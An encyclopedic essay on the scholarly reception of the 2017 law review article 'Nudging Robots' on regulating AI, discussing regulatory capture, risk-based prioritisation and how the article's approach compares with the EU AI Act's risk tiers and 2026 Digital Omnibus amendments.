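# The reception of "Nudging Robots" (2017) in scholarship on AI regulation

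## What "Nudging Robots" proposed

*Nudging Robots: Innovative Solutions to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Michael Guihot, Anne Matthew and Nicolas Suzor, is a law review article about how governments short of money and expertise can still regulate AI. All three worked in the law faculty of Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, Australia. When they wrote, general laws on privacy, negligence and product safety already applied to AI systems, but no major jurisdiction had passed a general statute on AI. They advised governments to begin by influencing AI developers without commanding them, and then to learn enough about the industry to regulate its riskiest parts first. Later writers mostly took up single parts of this argument.

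The authors dated their manuscript 28 July 2017 and posted it that August on SSRN, an online archive of working papers. The Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law published it in volume 20, issue 2, dated Winter 2017. The journal's repository also lists the issue under 2020 and uses that year in its recommended citation, so later works may give either year.

### Why public regulators should take part

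"Nudging Robots" starts from problems that already exist. Guihot and colleagues acknowledge the fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but they write that even if it comes to nothing, current applications cause enough concrete trouble to make people worry about how much control anyone has over the field. Two later works cite the article for examples, alongside other literature or in passing. Taeihagh (2021), in *Governance of artificial intelligence*, mentions care robots and networked medical devices, whose data others could use to watch the people who depend on them. Skeete, in the 2019 policy paper *The ‘AI problem’*, mentions autonomous weapons, which many consider an unacceptable risk to human well-being. Later in its abstract, "Nudging Robots" also refers to the risks of "runaway AI", a phrase that fits a little awkwardly with so modest an opening and that the argument does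 not need.

"Nudging Robots" says that regulation has become decentred, meaning that companies, industry bodies and others now make rules alongside the state. An airline that checks visas before boarding, an example from Skeete's discussion of "gatekeepers", does part of a government's enforcement work. A state that shares this work is not necessarily weak, since a strong government can delegate a good deal and still overrule its delegates.

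The weakness comes from two further changes, the shrinking of public resources and the growing power of technology companies. Taeihagh cites the article for the point that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple have huge advantages over governments in information and resources. Skeete draws a stronger claim from it, that governments are at an overwhelming disadvantage against the main AI companies, probably for the first time in history. The historical comparison is hard to check, but the argument depends only on regulators knowing much less than the firms they would regulate, which is easy to accept. Private firms have good reasons to keep their work secret and no general duty to share it. Skeete also credits Guihot and colleagues with observing that patent law protects firms' interests in new technology. Patents are an odd example of secrecy, because applicants must publish their inventions,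 and trade secrets, which Taeihagh mentions, hide much more.

Legislatures that do not understand a technology tend to write rules too general to impose specific obligations. Taeihagh again cites the article among his sources for this problem.

Industry, meanwhile, had begun to regulate itself through soft law: codes of practice, standards and guidelines that create expectations but that nobody can directly enforce. Some developers had also considered technical controls. Skeete cites the article's example of the "big red button" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a means of shutting down a system that turned against its operators. Soft law suits a fast-moving field because an industry body can amend a guideline faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but a company can ignore the guideline. Taeihagh, citing Guihot and colleagues, points out that where several sets of guidelines state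 different principles, governments will struggle to get developers in different sectors to apply them consistently to the same technology. He adds that companies heavily involved in drafting guidelines may let their own interests dominate the result.

"Nudging Robots" therefore concludes that public regulators have to enter the field despite their reduced authority. It calls for *ex ante* regulation, meaning rules or influence that apply before any harm occurs. Courts usually act after somebody has been injured, when a judge hears the claim and decides who pays. A regulator can investigate on its own initiative and set a standard before a product reaches the public.

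One could accept every premise so far and still want governments to wait. Skeete describes a "wait and see" school that would let markets develop and would not regulate on the mere threat of unknown future risks. He credits Guihot and colleagues with the reply that, after more than sixty years of AI research and development, nobody could fairly call it hasty to regulate now. This reply is weaker than it looks because, as Skeete himself notes, the field's dominant methods have changed repeatedly. A regulator can learn rather little about the neural networks in a driverless car from decades of chess programs. Skeete takes a better reply from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that a probability of harm is often reason enough to act. He adds the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that societies learned to make cars safe by having accidents and then inventing the seatbelt, but that this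 method becomes less tolerable as the damage from a single accident grows.

### Nudging the developers

In the first step, governments set expectations and send signals to the people and companies who develop AI. "Nudging Robots" calls this "nudging" and acknowledges that it is adopting the word for its own purpose. Most readers will know the word in another sense, from the book *Nudge* (2008) by the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. In that book, a nudge changes how a choice is presented to individuals in order to steer them predictably, while keeping every option open and leaving financial incentives much as they were. Examples include enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out and putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria.

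Neither sense of nudging involves forbidding anything, but the two differ in whom they target and how they work. A pension default steers people partly because they do not give it much thought, whereas a signal to a developer has no effect unless the developer notices it and works out what the government wants. If a health ministry announced that it expected makers of care robots to collect as little data as possible, it would be nudging in the sense of Guihot and colleagues, even though it would not have changed how any individual's choices are laid out. The title can also mislead because a separate literature discusses companion robots that nudge their users towards better behaviour, whereas "Nudging Robots" is about governments nudging developers.

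The order of the steps makes sense for a regulator with few resources, because stating an expectation costs little and takes less technical knowledge than drafting an enforceable rule. A company might respond because it cares about its reputation, or because it suspects that binding law will otherwise follow. But the government must know what it expects. Skeete cites the article for the view that societies should consider a code of ethics for robots and AI, and that such a code must reflect a broad consensus about values. Where no consensus exists, the government's signal will be weak or contradictory.

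Nudging also shares the main defect of the industry codes it is supposed to improve on, which is that developers can disregard it. A government guideline that no one can enforce is itself soft law. The first step adds a public voice to a conversation that companies had been having largely among themselves. "Nudging Robots" plainly does not treat this as enough, because it goes on to propose a second step that ends in regulation.

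### Learning from industry, then regulating

The second step requires public regulators to take part in the industries concerned and deal with them directly. Guihot and colleagues argue that this lets regulators gather information and begin to assess risks, so that they can then regulate the areas of greatest risk first. A regulator who has not studied an industry cannot tell which of its products are dangerous, and so cannot sensibly decide where to send a small staff.

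The proposal in "Nudging Robots" would move AI from near-total self-regulation towards what scholars call hybrid governance, a mix of industry standards and public oversight. Taeihagh cites the article when defining the term and lists several forms, including co-regulation and enforced self-regulation. In all of them, private bodies play a larger part than they do under traditional command-and-control regulation, and someone has to keep checking how power is shifting between the public and private sectors.

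The danger in such closeness is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. "Nudging Robots" recognized this danger, and Taeihagh cites it for the point that developers' informational advantage makes their technical expertise "particularly valuable" to regulators and so raises the risk of capture. An official who needs a company's engineers to explain which systems are dangerous will be inclined to see danger as the company sees it. The second step therefore informs regulators but makes them more dependent on developers, which is probably the proposal's hardest problem. Skeete discusses a partial remedy from the wider literature, which is to have auditors and certification agencies do some of the checking. They have less reason than the developer to bend the rules, although an auditor who wants to keep a client has some.

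The last part of the step, dealing with the greatest risks first, follows an established method that regulators already use for food safety, the environment and finance. Skeete, citing the article, breaks the method down as follows:

1. Regulators decide what kinds of risk, and how much of each, they are willing to tolerate.
2. They estimate how likely the various risks are to materialise.
3. They evaluate those risks and rank the organisations they regulate from low to high.
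4. They allocate their resources in proportion to the ranking.

An agency usually does this in consultation with industry and other stakeholders. The method, which can be called risk-based prioritisation, governs how a regulator spends its effort. It does not in itself impose heavier legal duties on the makers of riskier systems, unlike the risk tiers that the European Union later wrote into law.

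Regulators have had mixed experience with risk-based regulation. Skeete summarises criticisms made in 2012 by Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, that agencies may base their priorities on false assumptions, watch the wrong indicators, or spend so long analysing risks that they are slow to act on them. Regulators also face political limits. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which supervised the banks before the 2008 financial crisis, said afterwards that it would not have had the political support to be tougher during the boom years. The government abolished it in 2013. A regulator that ranks risks has to accept in advance that some low-ranked ones will turn into disasters, which is difficult to admit publicly. This would be harder still for an AI regulator, since it would have far less history than a banking supervisor from which to estimate probabilities.

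### The initial classification of risks

To begin ranking AI risks, Guihot and colleagues proposed what they call an initial classification, drawn from existing literature. They meant it to direct research towards pressing issues and to help people understand AI's various applications and their relative risks. They also insist that regulators cannot classify risks properly without sufficient knowledge of what they are regulating. The classification was therefore a provisional aid for regulators to correct as they learned more, rather than proposed statutory text.

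Skeete credits "Nudging Robots" with noting a complication for any such classification, which is that an application that poses little risk of one kind may pose a serious risk of another. Software that sorts job applications will almost certainly not kill anyone, but it could deprive many people of their privacy or their chance of work. To rank these risks in a single list, a regulator must weigh a small chance of death against a large chance of unemployment. Technical knowledge helps with estimating the two probabilities, but how much each harm matters is a value judgement that industry engineers are no better placed to make than anyone else.

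Sorting AI by risk also differs from sorting it by capability. Skeete cites the article in connection with a typology of "narrow, strong and general" intelligence, which he thinks policymakers could refine into something like the numbered levels of automation for cars. A narrow system can achieve a limited set of goals, such as playing chess or driving. A strong or general one, which did not exist when he wrote, could do any cognitive task as well as a human. Such levels give a regulator only limited guidance about danger, because a program that recommends films and one that picks out military targets are both narrow.

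### Two other proposals of the time

The year before, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer had published a more institutional plan in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), proposing a statute that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban uncertified systems, but liability rules would give companies a reason to seek certification. If a certified system caused harm, its makers and sellers would face only limited claims. Those behind an uncertified system would be strictly liable, so a victim could recover damages without proving that anyone had been careless. Scherer's agency would need technical competence from its first day to assess the systems it certified. "Nudging Robots" assumes a government that lacks such competence, and much of its proposal concerns how the government might acquire some. Its plan would require less from a legislature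 at the outset, but would give a reluctant company much less reason to cooperate.

In *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2017), Nicolas Petit, a law professor then at the University of Liège, sorted harms into discrete, systemic and existential externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. The three classes correspond roughly to isolated injuries, effects on society at large, and threats to humanity as a whole. Petit's scheme and the one in "Nudging Robots" both assume that different harms call for different responses. But a regulator with a small budget needs to know how likely a harm is as well as how large, and for that it would need the knowledge of the industry that Guihot and colleagues wanted it to collect.

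## What later writers cited the article for

Later writers have cited "Nudging Robots" mostly for its argument that governments know too little about AI and have too little leverage over the companies that make it. They have made much less use of its proposed remedy. Three works show this, although they use the article very differently. Skeete's 2019 policy paper cites it at least eleven times, Taeihagh's 2021 survey cites it nine times, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) cites it once.

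Three works are too few to show what most readers made of the article, and none of them is legal scholarship, although the article came out in a law review. Law reviews cite sources in footnotes, with abbreviations such as "20 Vand. J. Ent. & Tech. L. 385", and general citation indexes often miss these references. Legal uses of the article are therefore harder to trace than uses in policy journals.

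By July 2026, SSRN had recorded 1,155 downloads of Guihot and colleagues' working paper and 5,433 views of its abstract. These figures leave out anyone who read the published version on the journal's site, and many people download papers they never read. A citation total would be more informative, but an index could split the article into two entries because it has two dates, and the total would count an author who adopts a proposal the same as one who cites the article only in passing.

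### Passing mentions

Reuel and colleagues catalogue technical problems that make AI hard to govern, such as how an outsider could check what data a company used to train a model. They cite the article once, along with two later works, for a general point that opens their chapter on monitoring the industry. The point is that governance must be "forward-looking, future-proof, and adaptive", since AI is advancing quickly and its future is uncertain. This is hard to disagree with, and a reader would learn nothing from it about nudging or about why regulators are weak.

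Later in the same chapter, Reuel and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know who the participants in AI are and how they relate to one another. They add that a better understanding of the risks would help policymakers decide what to deal with first and where to put their resources. This is very nearly the second step of the remedy in "Nudging Robots", but they cite other authors for it. They may well have found the idea elsewhere, since regulators in other fields were ranking risks long before anyone proposed doing so for AI.

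One of Skeete's passing mentions could give readers who don't know the article the wrong idea of its subject. He cites the article, together with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, when he refers to people who believe that AI could pose a "non-trivial" threat to humanity. The article's argument, however, rests on present-day problems.

### An authority on the problem

Taeihagh wrote his survey as the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Policy and Society*, so he was summarising a literature and had reason to cite widely. His nine citations of the article are these:

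| Page | Point for which Taeihagh cites the article | Other works he cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | Regulations, taxes and subsidies may not be enough, because governments lack information and the technology keeps changing | None |
| 138 | Industry has begun to regulate itself through standards and voluntary codes | One |
| 142 | Others could use data from care robots and medical devices to watch people | Two |
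| 144 | Large technology companies have huge advantages over governments in information and resources | None |
| 144 | Regulators who fall behind produce laws that are too general or vague | One |
| 144–145 | Governments' four traditional "governing resources" cannot manage the risks of AI | One |
| 145 | Developers in different sectors may apply differing guidelines inconsistently | One |
| 145 | Regulators' need for developers' expertise creates a risk of capture | None |
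| 146 | Hybrid governance combines industry standards with public oversight | One |

Taeihagh relies on the article alone for three points: governments lack information, companies have it, and regulators therefore need the companies. The first point applies even to taxes and subsidies, where a government sets a price and leaves engineers to respond. To tax risky AI systems, tax officials would have to decide which systems were risky, and to revise that decision whenever the systems changed.

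Taeihagh does not list the four governing resources, but the phrase most likely refers to those the political scientist Christopher Hood set out in *The Tools of Government* (1983): nodality (a government's position at the centre of information networks), legal authority, money and organisation. These resources depend on each other. A government that has lost its central position will also find its legal authority harder to use, because it may have the power to ban a product without knowing which product to ban. Taeihagh concludes that governments must find new ways to acquire information and adopt policies that can adapt as AI changes, which is as close as he comes to the second step of the remedy.

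Taeihagh writes that "studies have highlighted" the risk of capture by AI industries, but the only study he cites for that sentence is "Nudging Robots". That article argued why capture was likely but did not measure how often it happened. The argument is a good one, but repeating it in a survey does not add evidence.

Skeete relies more heavily on the article, and it is the only source he cites in all but one of the places where he uses it. He also qualifies the strongest claim he takes from it, that governments are at an overwhelming disadvantage. Following Matthew Scherer, he expects the most significant advances in AI to come from large, established firms that courts and regulators can easily see. Such firms may know far more than the regulator, but the regulator at least knows whom to ask. That would be harder to know if thousands of hobbyists were developing a technology in private,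 however little money they had.

### What became of the remedy

None of the three works takes up nudging. One possible reason is that most policy scholars already associated the word with pension defaults and cafeteria layouts. Another is that the first step, in which governments send signals to developers, soon looked ordinary, and by 2021 scholars hardly needed to cite anyone for the idea. Taeihagh notes that more than a dozen countries released AI strategies in the first half of 2018 alone, and governments use such strategies partly to set out what they expect of developers.

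Later writers made more use of the article's proposal to mix public and private rule-making. Taeihagh uses the article, together with a 2016 paper on nanomaterials, to define hybrid governance, a term for several arrangements that differ considerably in how much the state does. In co-regulation, an industry body typically writes the rules and a public authority approves or backs them. In enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, which the state approves and can enforce. In meta-regulation, the state mostly supervises companies' own systems of control. The proposal in "Nudging Robots" would fit any of these, and Taeihagh does not cite it in favour of a particular one.

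Taeihagh treats adaptive governance as a related approach, in which governments revise their policies repeatedly as they gather information. His examples include laws that require regular risk assessments, and regulatory sandboxes, in which the regulator relaxes some rules for firms testing new products under supervision. The article's plan to learn about an industry and then regulate it seems to fit here at least as well as under hybrid governance, but Taeihagh cites other authors for adaptive governance. Reuel and colleagues do cite the article for the need to be adaptive. The article is vague enough about institutions that later writers could put it under either heading.

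Skeete reports the risk-first part of the remedy as a proposal, introducing it with "some have suggested", but does not adopt it. He prefers regulation that stays largely within each sector, so that the people who already regulate medical devices or cars learn about the software in them. He also wants regulators to take more precautions with safety-critical systems until engineers can agree on how to test them.

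No one seems to have published a sustained critique of "Nudging Robots". The closest is a passage where Skeete follows the risk-first proposal with Julia Black's objections to risk-based regulation. Black thinks that, besides its practical failings, the strategy contradicts itself and "can never, politically, speak its true name", because an agency that tolerates some failures in advance must still assure the public that it is in control and protects everyone equally.

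Black's argument dates from 2012, five years before the article, and concerns regulators in established fields, so it is not a response to Guihot and colleagues. It is also a better argument against announcing the method than against using it, because an agency that refuses to rank risks still has a limited number of inspectors. It will neglect some risks anyway, and will probably choose which ones based on recent news.

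Rapid growth is a harder problem for a regulator that addresses the greatest risks first. Skeete discusses such growth elsewhere in his paper but doesn't connect it to the proposal. He writes that digital firms can go from being too small for a regulator to care about to being too big to fail, skipping the stage at which regulators usually step in. In his example, the Chinese company Alibaba launched an online money-market fund that became the fourth largest in the world within nine months. A regulator that had ranked such funds by risk at the start of the year would have put this one near the bottom. The second step could catch such changes only if officials repeated their assessment often, which uses up the resources that the ranking was supposed to save.

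### The risk of capture

The main objection to the remedy is still that its second step brings regulators closer to developers, which risks the regulatory capture that "Nudging Robots" warns of.

Stamp (2025), in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, writes that capture can show up as weak enforcement, rules that industry has shaped, or the repeal of rules. It does not have to involve bribery or even bad faith. She distinguishes capture of an agency from capture of the lawmaking process and treats both as matters of degree. She draws three risk factors from research on companies including Uber and Google: the companies' information advantage, their disregard for existing rules, and consumers' demand for the product. Closer contact with industry could reduce the information advantage, but only if officials gain knowledge they can use without the company's help.

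In reply to this objection, the premises of "Nudging Robots" suggest that a regulator that keeps its distance from industry stays ignorant without becoming independent. If Guihot and colleagues are right, the industry also goes on writing its own codes in the meantime. There are clear limits to what a regulator can learn from outside. Reuel and colleagues point out that the two best-known databases of AI incidents log news articles, so they probably miss whatever companies have kept quiet and lack the technical details needed to explain a failure. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, also accept that some participation by industry is unavoidable and even desirable. The objection therefore does not show that regulators should stay away, but it does make the terms of their engagement very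 important, and the two-step outline does not specify those terms.

One of Skeete's case studies shows that closeness can achieve little by itself. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a computer that the supplier Bosch had designed for diesel engines checked the elapsed time, distance travelled and steering wheel angle to detect whether an official test was under way. If it found no sign of a test, it switched off the emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as in the company's stated test results. Researchers eventually got full access to the computer with help from hobbyists who modify engine settings to make their cars faster.

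Skeete tells the story as a lesson about software, but it is just as relevant to the second step. Regulators had been dealing with car makers for decades by then, yet the fact they most needed was one no company would have volunteered at a meeting. It came out because someone else could inspect the technology.

The obvious safeguard is for governments to have their own experts. Wei and colleagues recommend building up regulators' capacity and strengthening outside watchdogs, either of which would let officials check what a company tells them. But "Nudging Robots" assumes that governments are short of money and expertise, and a government that could easily hire enough good engineers would have less need of the article's advice. Still, a government need not spend much at first. A few engineers who can tell when an answer is evasive would be worth having before the conversations with industry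 begin, and they would be harder to recruit once the agency had got used to relying on the companies.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, argue for separating public from private interests and for binding rules on dealings between government and industry. Such rules would make it easier for outsiders to see who had influenced a decision. They might also make company engineers more guarded, and officials can learn a lot from engineers who speak freely. That drawback is probably worth accepting for decisions about what to regulate, but less obviously so for a technical briefing.

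More flexible regulation does not solve the problem. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) want rules to develop along with the technology, and they list regulatory capture among the risks of their own approach. A company that wants to weaken a rule gets a new chance every time the regulator reopens it, and it can usually afford to send someone to every meeting. The signals in the first step of "Nudging Robots" are at least as easy to revise as any adaptive rule, so they have the same weakness.

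Stamp would rely more on statute. She agrees with Guihot and colleagues that regulation should come before harm, but her model is the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which starts with legal requirements rather than signals. To get authorisation to put self-driving vehicles on public roads, companies must supply information and meet safety standards. The Act also specifies who is responsible while a vehicle is driving itself. A company that cannot sell its product without approval has a strong reason to disclose what the regulator asks for. Because the Act settles responsibility before any crash, the company also has less room to bargain over it afterwards. Stamp also expects such laws to encourage independent bodies with the technical expertise to investigate accidents.

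This moves the danger to an earlier stage, since companies can try to shape the statute itself. The history of the Act suggests a partial answer. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, both independent law reform bodies, to work out how to regulate these vehicles and consult industry and others. The commissions did much of the learning, and they would not have to deal with the companies afterwards as a regulator does. A government could organise the second step of "Nudging Robots" in the same way, with one body gathering knowledge from developers and another using it. This would require patience, however, as the Act did not become law until May 2024, and self-driving vehicles are a much narrower subject than AI.

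## How its idea of risk compares with the EU AI Act

"Nudging Robots" and the European Union's AI Act both tie regulation to risk, but for different purposes. Guihot and colleagues proposed risk-based prioritisation, which helps a regulator decide where to send its few staff. The Act, a general statute on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on companies according to tiers of risk.

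The difference matters most when no official inspects a product. A company whose product falls into the Act's high-risk tier will still owe the full set of duties.

Risk-based inspection and tiered duties are both older than AI regulation. Britain's Financial Services Authority began ranking firms by risk around 2000, and in 2005 the businessman Philip Hampton, in a review for the Treasury, urged British inspectorates in general to choose whom to visit according to risk. In product safety, EU law has sorted medical devices into classes since the 1990s, with stricter checks for a heart valve than for a bandage.

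Governments can use both ideas of risk at once. The national authorities that enforce the Act will probably have too few staff to monitor every system in the high-risk tier, so they will have to rank those systems, much as "Nudging Robots" recommends.

### The Act's tiers

The European Commission usually presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels. The top level covers banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet a long list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must let people know that they are talking to a machine. The bottom level covers everything else, from spam filters to most business software, and carries almost no duties under the Act. The levels overlap a little, since a high-risk system that talks to people also has transparency duties.

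An AI system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways, according to *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act. It is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before sale. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration.

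A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating traits such as their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, decides for itself whether a system qualifies. It must record its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask.

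Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the requirements for the high-risk tier. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse. They must test the system against measures set in advance and reduce the risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must examine it for bias. The system must keep automatic logs and come with instructions that state its accuracy. A person must be able to override it or halt it with a stop button or something similar. The "big red button" that Guihot and colleagues found at DeepMind as a voluntary precaution has become a legal requirement for high-risk systems, but the requirement does not apply yet.

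General-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, have separate rules outside the Act's risk pyramid. All providers must document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties and added new bans.

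| Rules | Apply from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | In application |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In application, but providers of older models have until August 2027 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In application |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In application |
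| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

The rules for the tier that takes up most of the Act's detail therefore do not yet apply. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. European standards bodies write those standards, with industry experts doing much of the drafting. A legislature had passed a binding law and then had to wait for other rule-makers, which is a fair illustration of what "Nudging Robots" meant by decentred regulation.

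Under the postponement, some systems can also remain exempt from the duties for longer than the new dates suggest. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but companies selling other systems have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

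### How the two schemes classify

| Question | "Nudging Robots" | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies? | Public regulators, using what they learn from industry | Legislators write the categories, and providers place their own systems in them, subject to official checks |
| What do they classify? | Applications of AI and the risks they pose | Intended uses and regulated products, and for general-purpose models their capabilities |
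| When? | After regulators have engaged with the industry, but before harm occurs | Before sale, and for the most capable models sometimes before training ends |
| With what legal force? | None, until a government makes rules for the areas ranked highest | Binding duties, with fines |
| How does the list change? | Regulators revise it as they learn | The Commission can amend Annex III, but a new ban takes legislation |

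The European Commission must review the Annex III list every year (European Commission, 2025). It can then change the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. This is slower than rewriting an agency's inspection plan but much faster than passing a new statute. The ban on AI "nudification", for example, needed an amending law, which legislators passed after such apps had spread.

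The Act also requires less of officials when a system is classified. The provider checks the system against the list, and an official who disagrees can later ask for the provider's reasons.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. A government following "Nudging Robots" might first announce that it expects developers to test such tools for bias against women or disabled applicants. Its regulator would then talk to developers and employers to find out how many applicants the tools turn away before a person reads their CVs. The regulator might make hiring software a high priority if the tools turned away millions of applicants this way, or a low priority if most employers ignored the rankings.

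Annex III of the Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. In its *Employment* guidance, the European Commission gives the example of a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list, and treats it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking. In *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

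Some related hiring tools are not classed as high-risk. Software that schedules interviews or checks whether an applicant really belongs to the bar is on the Act's high-risk list but exempt. A program that helps candidates tailor their own CVs is not on the list, because the employer does not control it. The Commission also exempts a tool that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, so the exemptions are evidently hard to tell apart, even for the Commission.

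Under the AI Act, a system's risk tier hardly depends on how many people it affects. A tool that ranks job applicants for a firm hiring six plumbers a year is high-risk, just like one that handles a multinational's applications. A regulator following "Nudging Robots" would almost certainly treat the two differently. But that regulator might never examine the small firm's tool, and an applicant it rejected because of her sex has been wronged just as much as one rejected by the multinational's.

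The article's scheme currently does better than the Act on timing. The developer of the shortlist tool has none of the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027, and perhaps not even then if it already sells the tool and doesn't change the design. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but a regulator that had started with signals and meetings could already be asking the developer about bias.

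### A highly capable general-purpose model

"Nudging Robots" refers to the risks of "runaway AI". The closest category in the Act is general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with equivalent impact. The Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, mention models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that are hard to keep under human control.

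A regulator that ranks systems by risk would struggle to place such a model. If a loss of control could harm a billion people and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected number harmed would be a million, which would put the model at the top of almost any list. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number would be a thousand, and hiring software might well rank higher. Regulators have no track record from which to judge which probability is closer to the truth.

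The Act avoids the estimate by using a proxy. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of training text). A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need

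6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the line. With half as many parameters it would need 6 × 10²⁴ and fall below it, whatever it could do. The Commission can still designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a provider above the line can contest the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

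According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a large training run could therefore have to report it before the model exists. The exemption for models used only for a company's own internal work does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules.

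The Act does much better here than the article's first step. The duty to notify gives officials some of the knowledge that Guihot and colleagues hoped officials would gain by taking part in the industry, without relying on the goodwill of competing developers.

### Whether the Act is truly risk-based

Some legal scholars deny that the Act is risk-based. They accept that regulation should follow risk, but argue that a risk-based law would measure each system's risk, weigh it against the benefits and base its categories on evidence. The Act mostly lists uses instead. Legislators added uses during negotiations with little explanation, and the Commission had admitted that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

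The critics say the Act is too strict in some places and too lax in others. A harmless tool can fall under Annex III because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then show why it should be exempt. Simple, predictable software can face the same duties as machine learning. Yet the Act does not cover military AI, and self-driving cars are mostly excluded. The critics also object to the 10²⁵ threshold, because smaller models can be just as dangerous, and because they believe France and Germany lobbied to set it at a level that would spare their own start-ups.

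The complaint about benefits is more persuasive than those about defence, vehicles and aircraft. The EU has little authority over national defence, and it intends to write matching requirements into the laws that already govern vehicles and aircraft. On benefits, medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that an opaque but very accurate diagnostic tool does more good than harm, and it is unclear whether the Act allows the same argument.

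The critics also object that fundamental rights do not fit on a scale of risk, since a practice either violates someone's rights or does not. This objection applies at least as strongly to "Nudging Robots", because a regulator that ranks risks must decide that some violations can wait. The Act, by contrast, gives everyone who applies for a job through a ranking tool the same protection on paper.

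The best argument for fixed categories starts with the difficulty officials would have in assessing each system on its merits, given the ignorance that Guihot and colleagues described. A developer can read a published list before writing any code, a court can apply it without estimating probabilities, and a company's lobbyists cannot reopen it for every product. The exemption for modest tasks weakens this advantage because it lets the provider judge case by case.

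The critics' position implies that governments should do more of what the article recommended and gather evidence before drawing up categories. The defence implies that a legislature can draw rough categories first and use them to obtain evidence through registration, documentation and incident reports. The Omnibus strengthens the second approach. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, now alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to provide access and explanations, and can appoint outside experts to help it understand the answers. These powers somewhat reduce the risk of capture, if the Commission hires enough people who can use them.

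Experience so far partly supports each side. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate category for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations, so the first list was out of date before it became law. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk, which were still a draft in July, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reported. Both facts suggest that Europe legislated before it knew enough. But the Omnibus did not change the uses listed in Annex III. In 2026 the EU lacked standards and supervisors, and a longer period of study would not necessarily have produced either. The statutory deadline at least gave the standards bodies a date to work towards.

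### Whether the article influenced the Act

The documented sources of the Act's risk tiers do not include "Nudging Robots", although influence is possible because the article came out first and also sorts AI by risk. In October 2019 the German government's Data Ethics Commission, an expert advisory body, proposed a five-level "criticality pyramid", ranging from applications that needed no special rules to ones the state should ban. The European Commission described this proposal in its February 2020 White Paper on AI, attributing it to the German body, and later called its own scheme a "pyramid of criticality".

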